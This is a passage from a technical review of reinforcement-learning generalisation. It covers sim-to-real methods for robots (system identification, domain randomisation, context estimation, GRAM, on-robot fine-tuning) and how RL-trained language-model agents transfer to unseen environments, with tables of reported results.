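| System identification | The simulator's parameters | Recordings of the robot's motion | No parameter values fit exactly |
| Domain randomisation | The training environments | None, unless used to set the ranges | The policy may still cope, without any guarantee |
| Inferring the context | The policy's inputs | Only the last few steps, while acting | The inference may be wrong |
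| Learning on the robot | The policy's weights | Typically thousands of steps | The policy can learn from the real physics |

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

System identification estimates a simulator's parameters from recordings of the real robot. An engineer sends the robot a series of commands and records its motion, then runs the same commands in the simulator. The best parameters θ are those that make the two motions match most closely:

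θ̂ = the θ that minimises the sum over time steps of ‖s_real − s_sim(θ)‖²

For instance, if a force of 2 newtons accelerates a frictionless cart at 2.5 metres per second squared, its mass must be 0.8 kg. In practice, several quantities are unknown at once, including delays and control frequencies as well as masses and friction.

Fitting a simulator's parameters is not enough if its structure is wrong. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a five-fingered robot hand. In each finger except the thumb, the last two joints move together. In the simulator they turned by roughly the same amount, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this before fitting the parameters. They report that the better model and calibration improved performance significantly.

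When nobody knows the right equations, a neural network can learn the simulator's errors from real recordings:

next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction

Aljalbout and colleagues describe residual models, which use recorded motions to correct a simulator, for soft robots and for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones. The correction is likely to be reliable only for motions similar to the recorded ones.

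The same fitted model can be good enough for one task but not for another. Xu and Tran trained a controller, without randomisation, to keep a pole upright in a detailed model of their cart. It worked on the real cart immediately and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees. A second controller, trained in much the same model to swing the pole up from below, rapidly switched the motor between strong pushes in opposite directions and broke a plastic wheel in under two seconds. The two controllers were trained with different learning algorithms, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

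### Randomising what remains uncertain

In an early success for domain randomisation, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*). On real pictures it was accurate to 1.5 cm, even when other objects partly hid the target, and a robot used it to grasp objects in clutter. The result shows that perception can transfer, but it doesn't show whether a policy can, because the network did not choose actions.

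Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics by randomising 95 parameters, including the mass of each segment of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its default. They did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms responded to the same commands with visibly different movements. An attempt counted as a success if the puck finished within 7 cm of the target.

| Policy | Success in varied simulations | Success on the real arm | Real attempts |
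|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, randomised physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps as extra input, randomised physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only, randomised physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The policies in the last two rows had the same kind of network, so comparing them isolates the effect of randomisation. The difference of 67 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, even with so few attempts. The advantage of the recurrent network over the other randomised policies is less certain. The recurrent policy still succeeded in 91% of attempts when the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change that training had not included.

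Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies with one source of variation removed at a time. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 64% with fixed arm masses, to 48% with fixed puck friction, to 29% with a fixed time between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. Each figure comes from only 12 to 27 attempts, but the results suggest that variation in timing and sensing can matter at least as much as variation in mass or friction.

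Choosing ranges for dozens of parameters by hand is laborious, so Akkaya and colleagues used automatic domain randomisation. Each range starts as a single value measured on the robot. The algorithm repeatedly picks a parameter, sets it to one end of its range, draws the others at random and runs the policy. After enough runs at that end, it averages the results. It widens the range by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is below a lower one. For example, if friction runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and the policy does well at 1.1, the upper end might move to 1.2. Training therefore starts easy and becomes more varied only as the policy improves.

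The researchers used this method and PPO to train a recurrent policy that solved a Rubik's cube with the robot hand. An existing program computed the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out without dropping the cube. It succeeded in 60% of attempts when undoing the scramble took 15 rotations of a face, but in only 20% after the hardest scrambles, which take 26. Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In some experiments, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, which are hard to judge from camera images.

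Wider randomisation ranges in simulation don't always improve performance on hardware. After a wheel broke, Xu and Tran added a filter that smooths the motor's commands and trained several new swing-up controllers. The only one that worked on the real cart was trained with three motor parameters varying by up to 5%. Controllers trained with four parameters or all of them varying by up to 10% failed, as did those trained without randomisation. Several of the failed controllers had swung the pole up in all 100 simulated tests at low and moderate noise. They trained only one controller per setting, so luck may partly explain which one worked.

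### Measuring first or randomising more

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) examines how much of the limited time on a real robot should go into measuring it. The study used a simulated pendulum, and a second simulator with a hidden mass and rod length took the place of the real robot.

In each run, they first applied random forces to the hidden pendulum for up to 50 episodes and recorded its motion through a noisy sensor. They then searched a grid of masses and lengths for the pair that best predicted each next speed. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), either at the estimated values or over a range around them, and tested it on the hidden pendulum without further learning. The table shows average returns over ten seeds; closer to zero is better.

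| Training parameters | Recorded episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | −771 |
| Random values from the whole plausible range | 0 | −749 |
| Estimated values | 5 | about −420 |
| Estimated values | 10 | −344 |
| Estimated values | 50 | −337 |

Ten recorded episodes gave nearly all the improvement. Randomising over the whole plausible range did not clearly beat the initial guess, even though that range included the hidden pendulum. Once any recordings were available, randomising around the estimate made the policy worse, and the widest range lowered the return by 165 to 198 points.

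The estimates did not have to be precise. After 50 episodes, their average distance from the true values was still 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Several combinations of mass and length probably produce similar enough motion for the same policy to work.

Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that the set-up favoured measurement, because only two parameters were unknown and some setting of the training simulator matched the hidden pendulum exactly. They expect randomisation to be more valuable when the simulator lacks some of the real physics. The widest randomisation ranges also included pendulums that the motor could hardly control, and 75,000 training steps may have been too few for such varied conditions. Randomisation did help when the initial guess was worse and there were no recordings.

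Randomising uses no robot time, so it doesn't take any away from measuring. Practitioners still have to decide how much variation to keep after measuring. Keeping none worked best for a pendulum with no unmodelled physics. The best amount may be quite different for real robots, since Peng and colleagues' arm succeeded with very wide ranges and its simulator was imperfect.

### Inferring the context while acting

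A recurrent policy can learn to infer the context by itself, while teacher–student training makes this a separate step.

In simulation, the true context c is known, including the friction and the robot's mass. A network f, the encoder, compresses it into a short list of numbers z = f(c). The teacher is a policy that receives z along with the current state and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a real robot nobody can supply c, so a second network φ, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the recent history h of states and actions. Its training minimises:

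‖f(c) − φ(h)‖²

The student is the same policy with φ(h) in place of f(c). If a legged robot steps onto ice and its feet slide further than expected, φ(h) should move towards the values the encoder gives for low friction. The networks' weights stay fixed, so this still counts as zero-shot generalisation. Rapid motor adaptation, a well-known method for legged robots, works this way.

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang et al., 2025) compares three ways of training such an estimator. The first trains it to predict the physical parameters. The second trains it together with a network that uses its output to predict the next state. The third trains it on the same objective as the policy.

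A real robot arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The tests used three surfaces and four boxes of different weights, and in a harder version the weight inside the boxes was also off-centre. Each trained policy made 60 attempts in each version. The table shows average success over three training runs.

| Policy | Centred weight, simulation | Centred weight, real | Off-centre weight, simulation | Off-centre weight, real |
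|---|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate of the context | 93% | 69% | 68% | 32% |
| Estimator predicts the parameters | 97% | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| Estimator helps to predict the next state | 99% | 78% | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator trained through the policy's objective | 97% | 78% | 59% | 31% |

Iannotta and colleagues conclude that knowing the context improves transfer, but the benefit depended heavily on how the estimator learned. Only the version that learned by predicting the next state was clearly better in both tasks. The version trained through the policy's objective was unreliable with off-centre weights. One of its three training runs failed even in simulation, though its best run reached 63% on the real robot, the highest of any policy in that task.

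Predicting the parameters may not have helped much because different values can have nearly the same effect. A 0.4 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.6 resists sliding as much as a 0.8 kg box with a coefficient of 0.3. An estimator can't easily distinguish these boxes by how they slide, and the policy may not need it to. Predicting the next state requires only the combined effect of mass and friction.

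Every policy did much worse on the real arm than in simulation, even though the real boxes' weights were within the range used in training. Much of the sim-to-real gap therefore remained even when the policy knew the context. The baseline policy had no memory, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate estimator works better than Peng and colleagues' recurrent network.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

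An adaptation module learns only from the histories it was trained on, so in unfamiliar conditions it may output a confident but useless estimate. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024; journal version May 2026) is designed to detect such cases and switch to more cautious behaviour.

GRAM's adaptation module takes a random input as well as the history, so it can produce several estimates of z for the same history. The estimates learn to agree on histories from training, and they tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. GRAM combines their average, μ, with a fixed "robust" value, which is a list of zeros:

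z = α × μ + (1 − α) × robust value

α = exp(−β × max(0, variance − δ))

The constants β and δ are set from the variances measured in the training environments. At or below the 90th percentile of those variances, α is 1 and the policy relies fully on the estimate. At the 99th percentile, α is 0.01 and the policy behaves almost as if it had received the robust value. To make that behaviour robust, the policy also receives the robust value during some periods of training, while an adversarial policy learns to push the robot in the most disruptive direction.

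Queeney and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat, solid ground with up to 3 kg of extra weight. The tests very different from training included a 9 kg load, a 10-degree slope, ground with 10 cm bumps and a frozen joint. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how closely the robot matched the speed it was commanded to move at.

| Method | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
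|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Teacher–student training | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the uncertainty check | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Teacher–student training was no better than plain randomisation once conditions became unfamiliar. Adversarial training did best in the hardest tests but lost some performance in familiar ones, while GRAM did well in both. The last row shows that most of GRAM's advantage over teacher–student training came from training against an adversary. Detecting uncertainty raised the score in the hardest tests by only 0.03 and slightly lowered the other two scores.

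The researchers tested three methods on a real four-legged robot that had to walk 6 metres. They ran each method five times in each of seven scenarios, for a total of 105 trials. In the four easier scenarios, which included gentle slopes and a frozen hip joint, all three methods succeeded every time. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, adversarial training 8.7 and teacher–student training 9.4.

| Difficult scenario | GRAM | Adversarial training | Teacher–student training |
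|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg load | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp leading to foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Teacher–student policies often failed when conditions changed partway through a trial, such as at the first step onto the foam. Adversarial training produced a wide, cautious gait that sometimes left the robot stuck. GRAM had 15 successes, compared with 2 for teacher–student training and 12 for adversarial training. Its lead over teacher–student training is convincing, but its lead over adversarial training could easily be chance. The hardware trials did not include plain domain randomisation, so they don't show how much GRAM improves on the usual method.

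Widening the training range can remove the need for a cautious fallback. When Queeney and colleagues included loads of up to 9 kg in training, teacher–student training became the best method for carrying 9 kg in simulation, and adversarial training was too conservative. Conditions that a designer can foresee therefore belong in the training range, with a fallback like GRAM's for the rest. The fallback may still fail if the real disturbance is very different from the pushes the adversary used in training.

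### Continuing to learn on the robot

A policy that keeps training on the robot can learn from physics that the simulator lacks. This is fine-tuning, not zero-shot generalisation, and the first updates can make the policy worse. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) investigated why in more than 100 training runs on three real robots: an arm that lifts a cube using camera images, a four-legged robot that follows speed commands, and a fast model car that parks at a target.

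SAC, the algorithm As and colleagues used, learns from a memory of past steps. Its value network estimates how good each action is, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. After training in simulation, those estimates reflect simulated physics. On the real robot, the value network therefore overestimates some actions, and the policy shifts towards them. The robot then reaches states that the value network knows even less about, which can cause further errors in what the researchers call a downward spiral.

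The remedy is to let the value network catch up before the policy changes. As and colleagues derive an approximate limit on how far an inaccurate value network distorts each policy update:

distortion ≤ constant × policy's learning rate × q^M × initial value error

M is the number of value updates before each policy update, and q (below 1) is the share of the error that remains after each value update. If q is 0.9, about 12% of the error remains after 20 updates. The analysis assumes that the value network starts fairly close to the right answer, so it explains the remedy but doesn't guarantee that the remedy will work.

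| Common choice | Result on the real robots | Choice that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the policy as often as the value network, at the same learning rate | No improvement on any of the three robots | One policy update per 20 value updates, at a lower learning rate |
| Starting with an empty memory | A drop in performance on the legged robot and the car, but not on the arm | Filling the memory with the starting policy's experience before any updates |
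| Discarding data from earlier real runs | Slower and less stable learning | Mixing old and new data, then gradually relying on the new |
| Training in only 128 randomised simulations at once | Good simulated scores, but much lower real rewards on the legged robot | Training in 8,192 at once |

Keeping the replay buffer from simulation also stabilised learning on the robot, even without first adding real data collected by the starting policy. Because the simulator's physics are slightly wrong, As and colleagues reduced the share of simulated data to zero over five episodes.

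The arm improved most visibly. Its starting policy found the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it. After about ten minutes of training, including resets, the arm succeeded almost every time. The car's starting policy overshot the target, but after 20 trials the car parked faster and more precisely. Starting policies trained with PPO also scored well below the fine-tuned ones on all three robots, so the initial shortfall was not specific to SAC.

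The legged robot's simulated training used a deliberately limited range of speed commands to leave room for improvement. A policy trained on the full range transferred well without any learning on the robot. The experiment therefore shows that learning on the robot can improve a weak walking policy, but not that a well-trained policy needs it.

The robots used a modest amount of real data. Before learning began, the arm and the legged robot each collected 5,000 steps to fill the memory, and the car collected 1,250, or about 21 seconds of driving. Most comparisons used three training runs per setting on each robot. The tests measured improvement at the task each robot was practising, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on one cube or one floor makes a policy worse elsewhere.

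Learning on hardware also requires a starting policy safe enough to run. People had to reset the robots between episodes and watch for danger, and a policy like Xu and Tran's first swing-up controller would have broken the machine before learning anything.

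## Do language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning carry over to new environments?

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning carry over well to harder tasks in their training environment, but usually only slightly to other environments, where some do worse than before training. In a 2026 study of five text environments, reinforcement learning raised a model's score by an average of about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Training on many environments often improves transfer, though adding more doesn't always help. Agents already have many of their abilities before reinforcement learning, so a high score in a new environment isn't enough to show that the training generalised.

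### What changes when the policy is a language model

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned to predict text from a vast collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. It therefore starts with information about shops, kitchens and search engines, whereas a policy for CoinRun starts from random weights.

A language-model agent reads an instruction and a record of the episode so far, then writes its next action. The action may be a plain command, such as "open fridge", or a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments. The environment replies in text. Because the record includes earlier mistakes, the agent can adapt within an episode, as a recurrent policy can.

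Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which limits each update as PPO does but needs no value network. The agent attempts each task several times, and GRPO compares the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

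A language-model agent's context includes the task, the website or simulated world where it takes place, and the available tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within one environment from adding environments with different rules. An unseen environment here is one that was not used in reinforcement learning, although the model's pretraining data may have included descriptions of it.

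### Harder tasks in the same environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen2.5 model. They used five environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (a grid world described in text).

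They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard based on the original 7B model's results. The table gives that model's scores on hard test tasks, out of 100 and averaged over eight attempts per task.

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
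| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced 64% to 94% as much improvement as training on hard ones. The rules and commands are the same at both levels, so an agent that learns them on easy tasks can use them on hard ones. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones second, as Xi and colleagues recommend, gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

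### Transfer to unseen environments

In the second test, each agent trained in one environment and then attempted all five. These are the 7B model's scores.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in unseen environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
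| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Gains in unseen environments averaged 3.4 points for the 7B model and 3.3 for the 3B model, but they were uneven. For the 7B model, training on other environments raised BabyAI scores by over 10 points on average but slightly lowered ALFWorld scores. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives an agent little help in correcting itself.

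Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the original model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained model searched for the key details.

Training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score by almost two thirds. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent's learned reliance on BabyAI's lists of available actions. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so this explanation is incomplete at best. The study reports no measure of variation between training runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

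Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that reinforcement learning in one environment mostly lowered success in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or the simulated laboratory SciWorld, with three runs each. One version of the model was first trained to imitate example episodes (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning then raised this version's success rate by 20 to 61 points in the training environment, but lowered it in all 12 tests on other environments, by 4.4 points on average.

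Lower scores on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld may reflect forgetting rather than a failure to generalise, because the imitation examples came from those environments. Sokoban was not in the examples, and success there fell from 14.1% to between 9% and 12%. Without the imitation stage, success on Sokoban rose slightly, from 12.5% to 12.8% or 14%. The imitation stage may therefore have made the model more likely to lose ability in environments the examples didn't cover.

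### Training on one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model on one environment and then another, for every ordered pair. They conclude that the agent largely retains what it learned in the first environment and performs at least as well in the second as an agent trained only on the second.

Their detailed scores support the first claim better than the second. Across the 20 pairs, the second stage lowered the score in the first environment by 2 points on average and by 9 at most. Scores in the second environment were on average 2.3 points lower than after training in that environment alone, and were higher in only five pairs. For example, training on ALFWorld and then BabyAI gave a BabyAI score of 75.6, compared with 88.8 after training on BabyAI alone.

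Training on a second environment also added little to zero-shot transfer. In the three environments not used in either stage, the average gain over the original model was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after one stage. The order of training mattered in some cases. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave 40.6 on TextCraft, while the reverse order gave 25.0.

Language-model agents trained on all five environments in sequence finished with scores comparable to those of agents trained on a mixture of them. By contrast, the drone-racing policy's success rate on earlier tracks fell to zero after each switch to a new one. The studies don't establish whether pretraining, network size or the training algorithm explains the difference.

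### More varied training environments

Two environments may be too few. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments that generate problems such as sorting lists and solving Sudoku puzzles. For all four models, accuracy on 50 held-out environments rose with each larger set. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so the comparison separates the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. However, these are reasoning problems rather than tasks that require long sequences of actions.

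For agents that use tools, *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score in four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Scores rose most between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on 1,827 environments that an AI agent built, each with its own tools. This training substantially improved results on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were new to the model. Results on these benchmarks did not improve for an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning only on code and search. The synthetic tasks resembled the tests more closely than programming does, so this similarity may have mattered as much as the variety of environments.

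Training on a greater variety of environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used up to 200 environments to train models that observe images, keeping total computation fixed. Performance rose and fell as they added environments. The table shows the 4B model's results in unseen environments.

| Training environments | Success, single-step tasks | Return, multi-step tasks |
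|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen evenly across categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 |

The last method chose environments that required different abilities and avoided pairs whose training updates pulled the network in opposite directions. Without the second criterion, the multi-step return fell to 6.8. Each of the 200 environments also received less training because total computation was fixed, so the full set might be the better choice with a larger computing budget.

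Training in a related environment may help an agent only a little in a new one. *State2State* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld's human-written tasks had limited benefit when the agent then trained in ALFWorld, but that an objective derived from the environment itself transferred better.

### Mathematics and code

Developers can check answers to mathematics and programming problems automatically, which makes these subjects convenient for reinforcement learning. The evidence that this training transfers to other subjects is mixed.

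Many kinds of training improve a model's mathematics. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four domains raised mathematics scores, but logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a 3B model trained only on games gained 21.8% in algebra. Variety among programming tasks also seems to help. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), 20,000 synthetic problems of four types improved mathematics more than 25,000 real programming problems did.

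Transfer from mathematics to other tasks is weaker. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved performance in code and science only marginally, and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.1 to as much as 24.1 but made coding worse. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics damaged other skills less than supervised fine-tuning did, but gains outside mathematics were still limited.

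Pretraining may explain much of this pattern. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that performance in mathematics, code and science gained most from training on other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and tables gained little. The paper suggests that pretraining covered the first group better, so training on other domains could help the model use knowledge it already had. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training on open-ended requests alone rarely produced step-by-step reasoning, so they added mathematics and science problems to encourage it.

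### Separating new skill from prior knowledge

A high score in an unseen environment can have several causes, and each requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Ability the base model already had | The same model on the same tasks, before and after reinforcement learning |
| Memorised facts or test answers | Real questions against equivalent questions about invented entities |
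| Test facts in the reinforcement-learning data | Training in a fictional world, then testing on real questions |
| Familiarity with an interface | The same tasks and actions, presented through different tools |

The first comparison measures what reinforcement learning added, but doesn't show whether the agent learned a new skill or became more reliable at one it already had. It also can't rule out contamination. If the pretraining data included the test questions, reinforcement learning may have only made the agent better at recalling the answers.

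In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) addressed the second and third causes. They trained models to search a collection of articles about fictional people and answer questions such as who is the sister of a friend of someone's parent. A program generated the articles and questions, so the training contained no real-world facts. The 7B Qwen2.5 model still improved from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

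Before training, the model scored 23.6 on questions about real entities and 15.6 on a matching set about invented ones. After training, it scored 39.1 and 40.6. Memorised answers can't explain the improvement on invented entities. Training on real Wikipedia questions, by contrast, kept or widened the gap between the two sets, but it gave better results on tests based on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia.

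However, the search interface was the same in training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to issue searches and format answers.

### Familiarity with an interface

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, isolated the effect of the interface by changing only the tool schema, which lists the available functions and their arguments. The 2,748 tasks stayed the same, and a translation program converted every version into the same underlying actions. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on either the original schema or a mixture of seven schemas.

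| Schema | Before | Trained on original | Trained on seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| All functions in a domain merged into one | 36% | 47% | 79% |
| Each action split into opening, writing and committing | 28% | 30% | 62% |
| Agent must look up functions before calling them | 7% | 13% | 75% |

Training with the original tools made little difference to the agent's performance on the two schemas that needed extra calls. Training on the mixture largely removed the problem, but only for kinds of change the agent had seen in training. On four existing benchmarks with altered tools, the agent gained an average of 3 percentage points with schemas from the mixture and 0.3 points with others. Newer models are also sensitive to the schema. Success varied by 32 points between equivalent schemas for both closed models in the study, including GPT-6 Luna.

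Renaming actions is a simpler test. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests agents trained by imitation by replacing action names with synonyms, such as "find" for "search", and rejecting the old names. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), an agent trained by imitation tended to keep calling old tools after the tools changed, while one trained by reinforcement learning sometimes switched to the new ones.

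### Findings from games and robots

The clearest parallel is that training on more environments can improve performance in unseen ones, as training on more levels did in CoinRun and Procgen. The tool-schema results also resemble those from domain randomisation, which helps most when test environments fall within the range of variation covered in training.

Randomising observations has a similar effect. Liu, Guan and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, in half of their training episodes. Compared with ordinary training, this raised success in 11 of 15 tests on other environments, and by an average of 2.8 points across all 15. Success in the training environment changed little. For the model that had first learned by imitation, however, eight of nine scores were still lower than before reinforcement learning.

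*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trains an agent to choose equivalent actions when the same task appears through two interfaces, using a consistency penalty much like the one in DrAC. This training improved accuracy under three groups of unfamiliar interface changes. The method still needs a program to translate tool names during use, because a misleading name can fool the trained agent.

None of these studies tests whether L2 regularisation helps language-model agents in new environments. The closest comparison involves a penalty, common in GRPO, that keeps the policy's action probabilities near those of the starting model. Liu, Tan and colleagues had to remove it before training could repair the difficult schemas, but they didn't test whether it protects performance in unrelated environments. The benefit of separate policy and value networks doesn't apply to GRPO, which has no value network.

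Two other findings from games and robots also have not been tested directly in language-model agents. No study separated a proxy goal from the intended one, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun, and none compared an agent's success in a simulated service with its success in the live version.
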